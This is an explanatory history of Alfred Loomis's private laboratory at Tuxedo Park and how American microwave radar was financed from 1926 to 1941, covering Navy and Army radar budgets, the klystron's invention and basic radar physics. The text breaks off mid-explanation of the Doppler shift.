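# Alfred Loomis's private laboratory at Tuxedo Park and the financing of American microwave radar, 1926–1941

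## Who was Alfred Loomis, and what was the Tuxedo Park laboratory?

Alfred Lee Loomis (1887–1975) was an American lawyer and investment banker who taught himself physics. From 1926 until November 1940 he owned and paid for a research laboratory at Tuxedo Park, a fenced colony of country houses some forty miles north-west of New York City. The laboratory did pure science until 1939, when Loomis turned it to military work. Its staff then built one of the first two American radars to use microwaves, radio waves shorter than about 30 centimetres. Late in 1940 its staff and radar work moved to the new Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which worked under a federal contract and designed many of the radars that the Allies used in the Second World War.

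Loomis's biographer, the journalist Jennet Conant, gave the usual interpretation of the episode in a 2002 interview for C-SPAN's *Tuxedo Park*. She said that the government could not prepare openly for a war it had not entered, that Congress had provided no money for this research, and that Loomis stepped in as a private financier. On this interpretation, Tuxedo Park is a precedent for using private money to start strategically decisive research before a legislature has made any decision. Whether the interpretation holds depends on what Loomis's money bought and what the government was already paying for.

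Most of what is known about Loomis comes from two people with personal ties to the story. Jennet Conant's great-uncle, the chemist William Richards, worked at Tuxedo Park, and her grandfather James Conant, president of Harvard, helped run American war research. The reviewer for American Scientist (2002) admired her book but complained that it had few source notes, made small errors about radar and overstated Loomis's part in the wartime laboratory. The physicist Luis Alvarez, a close friend of Loomis for thirty-five years, wrote *Alfred Lee Loomis*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. He never saw the Tuxedo Park laboratory and pieced its history together from what he learned from Loomis, his family and the scientists who had worked or stayed there.

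### Law, guns and utility bonds

Loomis came from a family of New York physicians, but his most important relative was Henry Stimson, a first cousin on his mother's side who was twenty years older. Stimson became what Conant calls a surrogate father after Loomis's parents separated, and he took charge of Loomis's money. Like Stimson, Loomis attended Andover, Yale and Harvard Law School. He graduated from Harvard Law in 1912 and joined Stimson's firm, where by 1915 he was a member specialising in corporate law and finance.

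Accounts differ on how much science Loomis had studied. *Alfred L. Loomis papers, 1926-1975*, a catalogue entry at the American Institute of Physics, lists his Yale degree as one in physics. Alvarez recalled that Loomis excelled in mathematics, took the usual gentleman's courses in the liberal arts, and stayed out of Yale's scientific school. Neither account includes any training in research.

Loomis had for years collected facts about artillery, a hobby that led him out of the law. When he joined the Army in the First World War, he knew more about modern field guns than his fellow officers did. The Army sent him to its new Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland (Conant credits Stimson's influence), where he took charge of experimental work on exterior ballistics, the study of a shell's flight after it leaves the barrel. The Aberdeen Chronograph measured a shell's speed more conveniently than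 existing instruments, which were bulky and slow. Loomis often gets sole credit for it, but he shares the 1921 patent with three other men. According to *Inside the "Cloistered Fiefdom" of an Unrelenting Gentleman Scientist*, James Case's 2002 review of Conant's book, the instruments that Loomis devised at Aberdeen stayed in use for twenty-five years.

He also brought home a low opinion of military habits. The New York Review of Books retells one of his favourite stories, about a soldier in a gun crew who always stood some fifty paces behind the others with one arm slightly raised. His post dated from when horses pulled the cannon and someone had to hold the reins, and nobody had abolished it after the horses were gone.

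After the war Loomis went into business with Landon Thorne, his sister's husband and a gifted bond salesman. The two took control of Bonbright and Company, an old investment house close to bankruptcy, and focused it on raising money for electric power companies by selling their securities to investors. According to Case, 8 per cent of American homes had electric wiring in 1902, 24 per cent in 1917 and 34 per cent in 1920, and the power companies would need enormous sums to reach the rest. Between 1924 and 1929 Bonbright, alone or with others, handled more than $1.6 billion of utility financing. Thorne handled the selling while Loomis did the valuations, for which he invented a special slide rule.

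In January 1929, in their last big deal before the crash, Loomis and Thorne helped the house of Morgan assemble the United Corporation, a combine of large power companies. They suggested a price for its shares, but Morgan insisted on a higher one, and the shares sold at once. The deal made them nervous. They concluded that buyers had stopped caring what anything was worth, and over the following months they moved most of their holdings into Treasury bonds and cash.

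Case's account and the historian Steven Shapin's *Talking with Alfred* both date the sale to early 1929. According to *Tuxedo Park to Greenwich*, Loomis told Howard Lenhoff, a biologist who met him in 1954, that he began selling around 1928 and sold "most everything except utilities". All three accounts agree that he was largely out of the market before prices collapsed on 24 October 1929.

Because he had cash, Loomis could buy when others had to sell. Conant told C-SPAN that Loomis made about $50 million between 1929 and 1934, and Case repeats the number. In the 2018 PBS Wisconsin documentary *The Secret of Tuxedo Park*, Conant put it at $30 to $40 million. Neither figure comes with a calculation, so the size of the fortune is an estimate, though nobody doubts that it was very large. In 1933 or 1934 Loomis left Wall Street. He and Thorne sold almost everything they owned and put the proceeds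 into a joint holding company, which Thorne managed for nearly thirty years. Loomis now had a large private income and his days free, and he didn't answer to an employer or board for how he used them.

Loomis had meanwhile become financial adviser to Stimson, the older cousin who had helped raise him. Shapin writes that Loomis made Stimson richer through good stock tips. Stimson, a lifelong Republican, served as Secretary of State under Herbert Hoover, and in 1940 Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, brought him back as Secretary of War, the civilian head of the Army. That same year, Loomis became head of the government's committee on microwave radar. Few private patrons of research have had such access to government, which makes it harder to treat Loomis as typical.

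### The house on the hill

The laboratory grew out of Loomis's friendship with Robert Wood, a Johns Hopkins professor whom many considered the best experimental physicist in the country. The friendship began at Aberdeen. In the summer of 1924, while visiting his aunts at East Hampton, on Long Island, Loomis called on Wood, who kept a home-made laboratory in his barn. Loomis began to drop in almost every afternoon, and one day he offered to pay for any joint research that Wood's department could not afford.

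The subject Wood had in mind was ultrasound, which is sound too high in pitch for people to hear. During the war he had learned of the French physicist Paul Langevin's experiments with using it to find submarines, in which the beam had killed fish. Langevin cared only about submarines, so anyone with a strong enough source could still study the effects of ultrasound on living tissue and chemical reactions.

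Wood and Loomis brought back two huge radio-transmitter vacuum tubes from General Electric's research laboratory in Schenectady. They used them to build an oscillator that applied up to 50,000 volts to thick quartz plates. Quartz changes shape slightly under a voltage, so a rapidly alternating voltage makes the plate vibrate and send out sound. The output was 2 kilowatts at frequencies from 100 to 700 kilohertz, which would still be state of the art, according to *The Dawn of Ultrasonics* (Acoustics Today, 2019). They set up the apparatus in Loomis's garage at Tuxedo Park and killed fish and mice with it, trying to find out whether the waves destroyed tissue or acted on the nerves.

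The garage soon became too small. In 1926 Loomis bought Tower House, a vacant stone mansion on a hilltop about a mile from his home, and converted it into a laboratory. Wood described a dozen or more research rooms, a machine shop with its own mechanic, and bedrooms for guests and collaborators. Wood's forty-foot spectrograph, an instrument that spreads light into its component wavelengths, was moved from the barn to the basement. Loomis became Wood's patron and, in effect, his private physics student.

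Until about 1933 Loomis was at the laboratory only on evenings and weekends, so other people ran it. Alvarez names P. H. Miller as its manager. Conant names Garret Hobart as its director, a wealthy young neighbour who had dropped out of Johns Hopkins and did not need a salary. A small group of scientists and engineers worked at Tower House all year, but most of the important scientists came as visitors, according to the biophysicist Britton Chance, a veteran of the Radiation Laboratory, in *Tuxedo Park* (2003). Richards, then teaching chemistry at Princeton, spent several summers there. His friend George Kistiakowsky also worked there as a young Princeton chemist, and the Princeton biologist E. Newton Harvey became Loomis's most regular co-author.

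Loomis hosted visiting scientists in comfort, bringing his conference guests out from the city by private train. When the German physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate, toured America in January 1928, Loomis held a conference for him in the library at Tower House, a room with stained-glass windows. The *Journal of the Franklin Institute* later published the papers, which filled sixty-five pages. The guest book lists Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg and Fermi, as well as Ernest Lawrence, Karl Compton and Vannevar Bush, who would be important in 1940. Tuxedo Park did not allow Jews to live there, so some of the guests could not have bought a house.

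Loomis also gave money away outside the house, usually anonymously. During the Depression, he covered the page charges of authors who could not pay them at the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. The journal told these authors that an "anonymous friend" would cover the charges.

### Sixty-six papers

A bound set of the laboratory's publications from 1927 to 1937 contains 66 scientific papers, about six a year. Alvarez counted 21 on ultrasound, 13 on the microscope-centrifuge and 10 on spectroscopy. The rest included work on timekeeping, physiology and brain waves. Loomis and Harvey's microscope-centrifuge let biologists watch a living cell deform while it spun, whereas previously they could look at it only afterwards.

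Loomis's name is on only eight of the 21 papers on ultrasound and the first of the 13 on the centrifuge. He preferred to start work in a field and then leave it to others. Acoustics Today lists 32 papers that he co-authored over his career and another 48 by collaborators whose work he sponsored.

Ultrasound was the most influential of these subjects. In 1927 Wood and Loomis published a paper on its effects on animals and tissue, which textbooks still mention. That year Richards and Loomis also reported that intense ultrasound sped up several kinds of chemical reaction, including the detonation of an explosive.

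Loomis's clocks are an example of how he used his wealth for physics. In 1928 he visited the London workshop that made the Shortt clock, then the most accurate in the world, which had a pendulum that swung freely in a vacuum. The makers had finished five and nearly completed a sixth, and the price was £240, about $1,200. Loomis ordered three and immediately wrote a cheque for the first. He mounted them at Tower House on brick piers that went down to bedrock, and then found that they kept time with one another suspiciously well. He suspected that gravity between the pendulums was the cause, but it was vibrations travelling through the rock. Turning the clocks to face inwards from the corners of a triangle stopped them from affecting one another.

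Loomis next leased a private line to Bell Telephone Laboratories and compared his pendulums with Bell's new quartz oscillators. A pendulum's rate depends on gravity and a quartz crystal's does not, so a regular drift between the two could reveal the pull of the moon. He built a device to record the drift and hired a team of women with desk calculators to analyze the data. The lunar effect appeared in the data, as theory had predicted, though nobody had detected it before.

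In the mid-1930s Loomis began studying the brain's electrical activity. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger had reported faint rhythmic voltages on the human scalp, but most American physiologists doubted the result because they could not repeat it. Loomis had better amplifiers than they did and worked inside a wire cage that kept out electrical interference. With Hobart and Harvey, he recorded the waves clearly and showed that they change abruptly when a sleeper moves from one stage of sleep to another. His son Henry was one of the subjects.

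This work left Loomis with a working shop, long experience with high-power oscillators, weak signals and precise timing, and acquaintance with many of the country's physicists. None of it had been related to detecting aircraft.

### What it cost, and what it was in law

No yearly figure for the laboratory's running costs is known. The three clocks cost about $3,600, but there are no comparable prices for the house, the wages or the General Electric equipment. Richard Bissell, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science and Security* (2002), writes that Loomis obtained $10,000 to support Tuxedo Park from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, the private research body that Bush ran. That money dates from the radar years, and Bissell's review contains at least one mistake (it wrongly describes Stimson as Loomis's uncle). Still, it is a reason not to assume that Loomis paid for everything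 at Tower House himself.

The laboratory's legal form is as obscure as its budget. The first paper from Tower House appeared as a communication from the "Alfred Lee Loomis Laboratory", and the usual later name was Loomis Laboratories. Alvarez lists Loomis as director of the Loomis Laboratories and president of a "Loomis Institute for Scientific Research", two posts that seem to concern the laboratory. The second title suggests that an incorporated body backed the laboratory at some point, but Alvarez gives no date for it and does not explain what it owned or paid for. Without the institute's charter or accounts, it is impossible to tell whether Loomis ran the laboratory as a personal expense or partly through an institution that could receive grants.

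### How radar works

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the small part that bounces back from whatever they hit. Microwaves are short radio waves, which behave much like light, according to Time's *Science* pages. They travel at the same speed, and an antenna can focus them into a beam.

Pulsed radar finds distance by timing. The transmitter sends a burst lasting perhaps a millionth of a second and then falls silent while the receiver waits. If the echo arrives after a time t, the wave has gone out and back at the speed of light, c, so the distance to the target is

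R = ct/2.

Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). If an echo arrives 100 microseconds after the pulse was sent, the signal has travelled 30 kilometres there and back, and the target is 15 kilometres away. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by 150 metres. The transmitter must also wait for the farthest echo before it sends the next pulse, so a range of 150 kilometres requires a thousandth of a second between pulses. A plain continuous wave cannot be timed this way because it has no beginning that the receiver could recognise in the echo.

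Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution developed the pulse method in 1925 to measure the height of the electrically charged layers in the upper atmosphere. *Index*, a volume in the MIT Radiation Laboratory's series on its wartime work, describes this in its foreword as the first true radar.

A radar finds a target's direction with its antenna, and its precision depends largely on the wavelength. Straight ahead of a dish, the waves from all parts of its surface arrive in step and add up. Off to one side, they have travelled slightly different distances. At the angle where the path from one edge is a full wavelength longer than the path from the other, the wave from each part of the dish is exactly out of step with the wave from a part half a dish away, so they cancel. For small angles, this happens at λ/D, the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, as the course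 text from MIT OpenCourseWare derives. The same ratio gives the approximate width of the useful beam in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees).

A dish 1 metre across, working at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, thus has a beam about 6 degrees wide (a tenth of a radian). At a wavelength of 1.5 metres, an antenna has to be 15 metres across to produce the same beam. The rule of thumb agrees with a worked example in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Radar Antennas* (2002), in which a 5-metre antenna at a wavelength of 1 metre has a beam of 12 degrees.

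A fighter cannot carry the 15-metre antenna that can be built on the ground, since it would be wider than a Spitfire's wingspan. The British fitted radar with a 1.5-metre wavelength into night fighters and anti-submarine aircraft, but the small antennas produced broad beams that hit the ground as well as the target. The first ground echo comes from directly below, at a distance equal to the aircraft's height, and ground echoes tend to drown out anything farther away. A night fighter at 3,000 metres would therefore have trouble detecting a bomber more than 3 kilometres away. A narrow microwave beam pointed forward mostly misses the ground.

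Gun-laying, the aiming of anti-aircraft guns, requires accurate angles above all. At a range of 10 kilometres, an error of one degree puts the shell about 175 metres off. With short waves, a dish small enough to turn quickly with the target can form a narrow beam, which makes the angle much easier to measure. Short waves also waste less energy, because an antenna of fixed area concentrates power along the beam in inverse proportion to the square of the wavelength. Shortening the wavelength from 1.5 metres to 10 centimetres increases that concentration 225 times.

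The difficulty with microwave radar was generating enough power. A radar signal spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. Doubling the range therefore takes sixteen times the power. In 1939 engineers could build strong transmitters for longer wavelengths, but they had no tube that could produce nearly as much power at 10 centimetres. Alvarez recalled that everyone agreed on how much better microwave radar would be, but that anyone developing a powerful enough source of pulses seemed unlikely.

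## Had the government already paid for radar research?

The federal government had been paying for radar research for eight years when Loomis took up the subject in 1939. The Naval Research Laboratory, which the Navy opened in Washington in 1923, did most of the work. David Allison, the laboratory's historian, wrote its official account, *New Eye for the Navy* (1981). He had an obvious interest in the laboratory's reputation, but much of his book is about how little the Navy cared for research.

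### A part-time project

In 1922 the Navy radio experts Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young noticed that a passing ship disturbed a signal they were receiving, but the Navy did not follow it up. On 24 June 1930 their colleague Lawrence Hyland was measuring the strength of a radio beam near an airfield when his meter swung whenever an aeroplane flew over. His receiver was picking up two waves, one straight from the transmitter and the other reflected by the aircraft. As the aircraft moved, the length of the reflected path changed, so the two waves fell in and out of step and the signal rose and fell. At the frequency of these early experiments, each full swing meant that the reflected path had changed by one wavelength, about 9 metres. The effect showed that something was moving nearby, but not how far away it was.

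Taylor sent an eleven-page report to the Bureau of Engineering, the Navy office responsible for ships' machinery and radio. In January 1931 the bureau made detecting enemy ships and aircraft by radio an official project. It provided no money for new staff, and nobody worked on the project full time. By July 1932 the group had detected aircraft nearly 50 miles from the transmitter under special conditions. A year later the engineer in charge was on furlough, and the one man left was dividing his time between radar and another project.

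The method also worked well only when the transmitter and receiver were far apart, which is impossible on a ship, and more staff might not have solved that problem. Taylor thought the method might still help the Army guard places on land, and in January 1932 the Secretary of the Navy wrote to the Secretary of War about it.

Meanwhile, the Naval Research Laboratory nearly lost its freedom to do such research. Captain Stanford Hooper, the director of naval communications, believed that private companies should do the Navy's research. In late 1931 he and the head of the Bureau of Engineering persuaded the Secretary of the Navy to put the laboratory under the bureau. The Bureau of the Budget also proposed ending the laboratory's separate appropriation and giving the money to the Bureau of Engineering. The House subcommittee on naval appropriations rejected that proposal after hearings in March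 1932. Congress continued to fund the laboratory directly and left the choice of projects almost entirely to the laboratory's staff.

### Pulses, and $100,000 from Congress

Members of the same subcommittee visited in February 1934 and saw the radio detector at work. Soon afterwards, Young persuaded Taylor to try short pulses instead of continuous waves. The job went to Robert Page, a young physicist.

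In December 1934 Page sent pulses out over the Potomac while a small aircraft flew up and down the river. Echoes appeared on his screen, but only when the aircraft was so close that it was easier to see or hear. The main problem was the receiver, because a sharply tuned circuit keeps oscillating after a strong pulse, and this hid the echo. Circuits that stop oscillating quickly amplify less, so Page needed many of them in a row. He could not calculate how they would behave together until he found the mathematics in a French journal. Support for radar was so weak that he built the new receiver under the budget of a communications project.

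Early in 1935 Taylor and Harvey Hayes, the head of the laboratory's sound division, went to see James Scrugham, an engineer by training and the most influential member of the subcommittee. They asked for money for long-term research, particularly on microwaves and ultrasound. Taylor recalled that they left discouraged, but that Scrugham telephoned the following Monday to say that the committee had agreed to an extra $100,000. ETHW's online chapter *Birth of Radio Location in the United States Navy* gives the same account. The budget figures support it. The laboratory's direct appropriation rose 51 per cent, from $204,916 in fiscal 1935 to $310,000 in fiscal 1936, and stayed at about that level or higher until the war.

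Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* credits the 1934 demonstration with persuading the subcommittee. Allison found no record of how the congressmen reacted, and only infers from the later increase that the visit had impressed them.

The $100,000 was for research in general, and radar received only part of it. About $56,000 went to scientific staff and $20,000 to workshop labour, spread over many projects. The laboratory ranked microwaves first and pulse radar well down its list. The Bureau of Engineering, under its new chief, Harold Bowen, moved radar up to third. In November 1935 Page finally got a full-time partner, Robert Guthrie, and Taylor gave the two men six months to produce results.

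By spring 1936 their set, which used a wavelength of about 11 metres, could detect aircraft more than 40 kilometres away. They then shortened the wavelength to 1.5 metres so that the antenna would fit on a ship. In 1939 an improved set called the XAF went to sea on the battleship *New York*. According to *Invention & Technology*, it detected ships at ten miles and aircraft at fifty. The Navy ordered twenty near-copies, named CXAM, from the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). The first went into service on capital ships in 1940, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*.

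### Two failed attempts at microwaves

None of these sets used microwaves, although both services had already spent public money on microwave work. In 1933 Deke Parsons, a naval officer at the laboratory, proposed a microwave set that would track unseen ships and aircraft for the Navy's guns. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, replied that it had no money to spare. The Bureau of Aeronautics did support some microwave work as part of a project to measure an aircraft's height and drift. In February 1935 it complained that the project had cost $21,000 over four years and suggested spending less until better vacuum tubes were available.

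The extra appropriation allowed microwave research to continue. For the rest of the 1930s, three to five people at the laboratory worked on it full time. They used continuous waves because they believed that no tube could give enough power for pulses. In May 1936 they detected a brick chimney half a mile away. In April 1937 they tested a set with a wavelength of 25 centimetres on the destroyer *Leary*, and its greatest range was 2 kilometres. A 1.5-metre pulse set on the same ship did far better. The laboratory continued to study microwaves but stopped trying to build continuous-wave microwave radar and waited for industry to develop more powerful tubes.

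In the Army, the main believer in microwaves was William Blair, who had studied them for his doctorate under the physicist Albert Michelson. In 1926 he suggested a project to detect aircraft by radio, but the Coast Artillery and the Ordnance Corps thought their sound locators, which listened for engines, were good enough. Four years later Blair became director of the Signal Corps Laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. The Army wanted above all to aim searchlights and anti-aircraft guns, which required knowing an aircraft's direction accurately. When Blair saw the Navy's continuous-wave equipment in December 1930, he was unimpressed because it showed that aircraft were nearby but not where each one was.

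Blair's staff first tried to detect the heat of aircraft engines, but infrared radiation did not get through fog or cloud. In 1932 they began to study microwaves as well, with about five men working part time. In 1934 they ran experiments with RCA engineers on the New Jersey coast, but picked up reflections only at short distances because their equipment, like the Navy laboratory's, lacked power.

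One of Blair's researchers, William Hershberger, had previously worked at the Naval Research Laboratory. On a visit there early in 1936, he learned about Page's pulses. That spring he and a colleague began to build a pulse radar, and by autumn the Signal Corps had switched from microwaves to wavelengths of 1.5 to 3 metres. How much the Army's radar drew on the Navy's work is disputed. Hershberger had thought of a form of pulses in 1933, and Blair had proposed them in his annual report for 1934. Page insisted in 1980 that the Army had taken several important features of its design from his laboratory, directly or indirectly. Allison found no official records that settled the matter.

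Army radar had even more trouble than Navy radar in getting new money. In July 1936 the Signal Corps project received $80,000, but this came from the regular annual appropriation, at the expense of other work, because requests for additional funds had failed. *Signal Corps The Emergency* (2024), the online edition of the Army's official history, lists "meager appropriations" among the Signal Corps's difficulties in its introduction. The Army nevertheless had production contracts by August 1940 for the SCR-268, which aimed searchlights and guns, and the SCR-270, which could detect large aircraft up to 120 miles away.

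### Britain and Germany

Britain started later than the United States but moved much faster. On 26 February 1935, researchers working with the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt picked up reflections from an aircraft about eight miles away. This was no more conclusive than Page's test two months earlier, but the British government was worried about German bombers and responded with growing sums of money and a new research station. By spring 1939 it had twenty Chain Home stations covering the whole east coast. (Wikipedia dates the first operational network to December 1935, but by Allison's account the first station was working only experimentally in March 1936 and the Royal Air Force took it over in May 1937.) Germany also had good equipment, which one historian quoted in *MIT Radiation Laboratory* judged to be about a year ahead of American sets.

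American radar design was not far behind Britain's at the longer wavelengths. When British and American officials compared their equipment in September 1940, they found that the American CXAM was almost identical to Chain Home Low, the British radar for detecting low-flying aircraft. Britain's great advantage was that it had more people working on radar and more sets in use. It had about 500 development engineers on radar, whereas the Naval Research Laboratory had eighteen.

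### Did secrecy hold American radar back?

Alvarez blamed the armed services for the state of American radar. He wrote that they had treated it with "excessive secrecy" and that no outsiders had learned of it, not even the real professionals in radio engineering, who he thought could have made it a useful military tool. He cited Pearl Harbor as evidence of radar's "dismal state".

The Navy laboratory's records contradict this sweeping version of the charge. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories independently noticed reflections from aircraft and published the observation in 1933. In July 1937 the Navy showed its pulse radar to three men from Bell. One of them, E. L. Nelson, found the results almost unbelievable. He said Bell would probably never have taken on such a problem, and the Navy was fortunate not to need a board of directors' approval. In February 1940 Page reported that his laboratory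 had fully briefed Bell, RCA, General Electric and the Signal Corps before any of them made important progress. Page was claiming credit for his own laboratory, but the Bell visit is well documented, and these companies employed many of the country's best radio engineers.

Pearl Harbor is a poor example too. An SCR-270 radar in Hawaii detected the approaching Japanese aircraft, but the operators' superiors mistook them for American bombers.

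Alvarez had a better case that these contacts were limited. Bell's engineers saw the pulse equipment two and a half years after Page first tested it. When the Navy raised the project's classification to secret in June 1936, the laboratory's monthly reports stopped mentioning radar, and the Signal Corps lost a regular source of information. In 1939 Parsons, who had proposed microwave gunnery radar six years earlier, boarded the *New York*, asked about its new antenna and was threatened with a court martial. The pre-1940 briefings that Allison describes were for manufacturers and the Army, not university physicists like those who visited Tuxedo Park. In September 1940, the head of the Signal Corps still objected to letting the British share their secrets with the NDRC, the new civilian research committee.

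Secrecy does not, however, explain the slowest years, 1931 to 1934, when the Navy's project suffered mainly from a lack of staff, money and interest, and from a method that would not work on a ship. British radar was also secret, yet the government brought in civilian scientists and gave them the means to do the work. Alvarez, one of the American outsiders who joined in 1940, may have overestimated what outsiders could have done earlier without a strong source of microwaves.

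### What was left for private money to do

In 1939 there was still no microwave source powerful enough for radar. The klystron was too weak, and the cavity magnetron did not yet exist. Without microwaves, aircraft radar needed such bulky antennas that the American service laboratories had not tried to build it. Early in 1940 Page saw little prospect of a practical radar at wavelengths much below 75 centimetres, and his laboratory was leaving that search to private companies.

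Bell's parent, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), privately funded American radar before Loomis did. In late 1937 it decided to pay for the research itself because the Navy's rules for development contracts did not allow for anything so speculative. Bell's engineers chose wavelengths of roughly 43 to 60 centimetres, a little longer than microwaves. By mid-1939 they could detect targets at up to about 25 kilometres. They demonstrated the equipment to the Army and Navy in July, and the Navy then gave the company a contract for a shipboard set.

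Conant's statement that Congress had provided no money for this research is wrong about radar in general and about microwaves in particular, which had priority for the extra money Congress gave the Navy laboratory in 1935. Loomis filled a smaller gap than Conant implied. By 1939 both services had abandoned their attempts to build microwave radar, Bell was working at longer wavelengths, and university physicists had no federal programme to join. Loomis paid for civilian scientists to build and test a microwave radar before federal contracts for such work began in late 1940.

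## What radar did the Tuxedo Park laboratory build, and how well did it work?

The Tuxedo Park laboratory built a continuous-wave Doppler radar, which transmits without pause and detects movement from a change in the frequency of the echo. Its microwaves came from a klystron, a vacuum tube invented at Stanford University in 1937. By 1940 the set could detect moving cars and aircraft, but it could not measure their distance.

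### Why Loomis turned to military work

In early 1939 Loomis was still best known among physicists for his research on brain waves, and he lectured on it at Berkeley that year. He was already worried about events in Germany, and his granddaughter Jacqueline Quillen told PBS Wisconsin that he took the removal of Jews from German universities as a warning. He offered to pay for several of the removed scientists to come to America, housed them and found them jobs.

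The film dates Loomis's decision to do something about Germany to 16 January 1939, when Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi supposedly visited Tower House with the news that scientists had split the atom. That date is doubtful, since Bohr's ship only reached New York that day. Loomis chose radar at the prompting of Karl Compton, the president of MIT. In Conant's account, Compton told him that radar would be one of the most important weapons of the coming war, and that MIT had a group working on it but could not afford the equipment and aircraft it needed. That spring, before the war in Europe began, Loomis dropped his other experiments to study radar.

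### The group at MIT

Edward Bowles, a professor of electrical engineering who was good at finding outside money, led the MIT group. Before Loomis, he had a rich patron in Colonel Edward Green, a radio enthusiast, and from 1926 he directed a research station at Round Hill, Green's Massachusetts estate. Much of the later work there aimed to help pilots fly in fog, and the Navy, the Army Air Corps and the Bureau of Air Commerce contributed to it. Green died in June 1936, his heirs and the tax authorities went to court over the estate, and the programme moved back to MIT in 1937.

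In 1937 Bowles began a project to guide landing aircraft by radio. Federal civil aviation officials and the Sperry Gyroscope Company, which made aircraft instruments, funded it. The project used microwave research by Bowles's colleague Wilmer Barrow, and by 1939 it had led to a separate effort to detect aircraft. Bowles secured sponsorship for that effort from Sperry, the Army Air Corps and Loomis's laboratory.

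Compton may well have been right that MIT had no money of its own for radar, but Loomis was not the group's only backer. Federal agencies had been paying for part of its research for years. It is unclear how much each of the three sponsors gave, so it is impossible to say whether Loomis gave the most or whether the work would have stopped without his money. Unlike the other sponsors, he also offered a well-equipped laboratory where the group could quickly turn its ideas into a working radar set.

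### From Stanford to Sperry to Loomis

Russell and Sigurd Varian, two brothers with no university posts, invented the klystron. Russell had studied physics at Stanford and worked in television, and Sigurd had been an airline pilot. According to Computer History Wiki's *Russell and Sigurd Varian*, the rise of Nazism convinced them in about 1935 to work on radar, and they decided that microwaves were the best way to do it. They set up their own laboratory in Halcyon, a small town in California, but they had no good way of generating microwaves.

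They turned to William Hansen, a Stanford physicist and Russell's former college roommate. Hansen had invented the cavity resonator, a hollow metal chamber in which microwaves of a particular frequency build up, much as a note builds up in an organ pipe. According to the history published by Stanford's Ginzton Laboratory, he had wanted high-frequency waves for a different purpose, accelerating particles to high energies.

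Hansen persuaded Stanford to take the brothers on as research associates. According to History San José's *Perham Collection Creator Profile*, they got laboratory space and $100 a year for equipment, and Stanford would get half of any royalties from their patents. The agreement dates from April 1937, and Russell had the basic idea for the klystron in June. A chronology in the Online Archive of California dates the first tests in which the tube oscillated to 19 and 21 August. The inventors announced the klystron publicly in early 1939.

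Even $100 mattered to Stanford. In the 1930s the university budgeted only $3,000 to $4,000 a year for research by its whole faculty (Rebecca Lowen, *Transforming the University*, 1991), about as much as Loomis had spent on three clocks.

Sperry had much more to spend. It contracted with the inventors for further work, and the records that Lowen cites list yearly contributions to Stanford's microwave research from 1937–38 on. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Edward Leonard Ginzton* (2024), in 1939 Hansen recruited Ginzton, who was finishing a doctorate in electrical engineering, to help develop the tube.

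Some physicists disliked working for a company. David Webster, the head of Stanford's physics department, had contributed to the theory of the klystron, but he left the project in December 1939. He complained that "science and patents don't mix any more than oil and water."

The patents belonged to the Varians and Stanford. Sperry bought an interest in them and built a small klystron factory at San Carlos, near the university. Alvarez wrote that Loomis was the factory's first customer and arrived chequebook in hand, as he had at the clockmaker's workshop in London. Alvarez did not record how many tubes Loomis bought or what he paid.

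None of this work depended on secrets. *Velocity Modulation of Electron Beams*, published in QST in May 1939, introduced the principle of the klystron to amateur radio operators. Loomis had the money to buy the new tubes as soon as they were for sale, and he didn't need anyone's permission. The Army or Navy could have bought them too, but by then both had given up trying to build microwave radar.

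### How a klystron makes microwaves

In an ordinary radio tube, electrons travel from a hot cathode to a positively charged plate, and a wire grid between the two controls how many get through. The signal is a changing voltage on the grid. The tube works well as long as an electron gets past the grid before the voltage changes much.

At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the voltage goes through three billion cycles a second. An electron accelerated by 100 volts moves at about 6,000 kilometres a second, but travels only 2 millimetres during one cycle. The grid's voltage can therefore reverse while the electron is still crossing the gap, pushing it forward and then pulling it back. Engineers could make the gaps smaller, but very small tubes overheat if they handle much power.

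The klystron makes use of the electrons' travel time. TV Technology's *Agilent Purchases Varian* repeats Ginzton's recollection that Russell Varian explained it by describing traffic on the road from San Francisco to Palo Alto. If cars leave the city in a steady stream but at different speeds, the fast ones catch up with the slow ones ahead and the traffic forms clumps.

In the tube, this happens in four steps:

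1. An electron gun fires a steady beam down the tube, with all the electrons moving at nearly the same speed.
2. The beam crosses a gap in the first cavity resonator, where there is a weak microwave voltage. Electrons that cross during one half of the cycle slow down slightly, and those that cross during the other half speed up.
3. The beam then drifts through a space with no microwave voltage. The faster electrons catch up with slower ones that left earlier, and the steady beam becomes a series of bunches, one for each cycle.
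4. The bunches cross a gap in a second resonator, tuned to the same frequency. They arrive when the voltage there opposes their motion, so they slow down and give up some of their energy to the microwaves in the resonator. An antenna can then radiate it.

In a hypothetical tube (the round numbers here are not those of a real Stanford tube), the gun accelerates the electrons with 1,000 volts and the first resonator adds or removes up to 50 volts. The fastest electrons then travel about 5 per cent faster than the slowest. They start half a cycle behind and catch up after about 6 centimetres, so the whole process fits in a handheld tube.

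The second resonator gives out more power than the first takes in, so the tube is an amplifier. Feeding a little of the output back to the first resonator keeps the tube running without an outside signal, which makes it the oscillator a radar transmitter needs. *Early Klystron Amplifier*, a description of a Sperry tube made in about 1940, mentions a loop of cable to carry the feedback.

In 1940 the early klystron produced about one watt at 10 centimetres, so the tubes available to Loomis were much too weak to send useful pulses over long distances. Engineers were working on stronger versions, and that November the magazine *Electronics* put one by Westinghouse on its cover.

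### How the set detected motion

A wave returns at a slightly higher frequency when it bounces off an approaching object and at a slightly lower one when the object is receding. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren drop in pitch as it passes.

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Every time the car moves 5 centimetres closer, the wave's path to the car gets 5 centimetres shorter and so does the path back. The whole trip is then one wavelength shorter, and the receiver has picked up one extra cycle. For an object moving at speed v, the number of extra cycles a second is

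frequency shift = 2v/λ,

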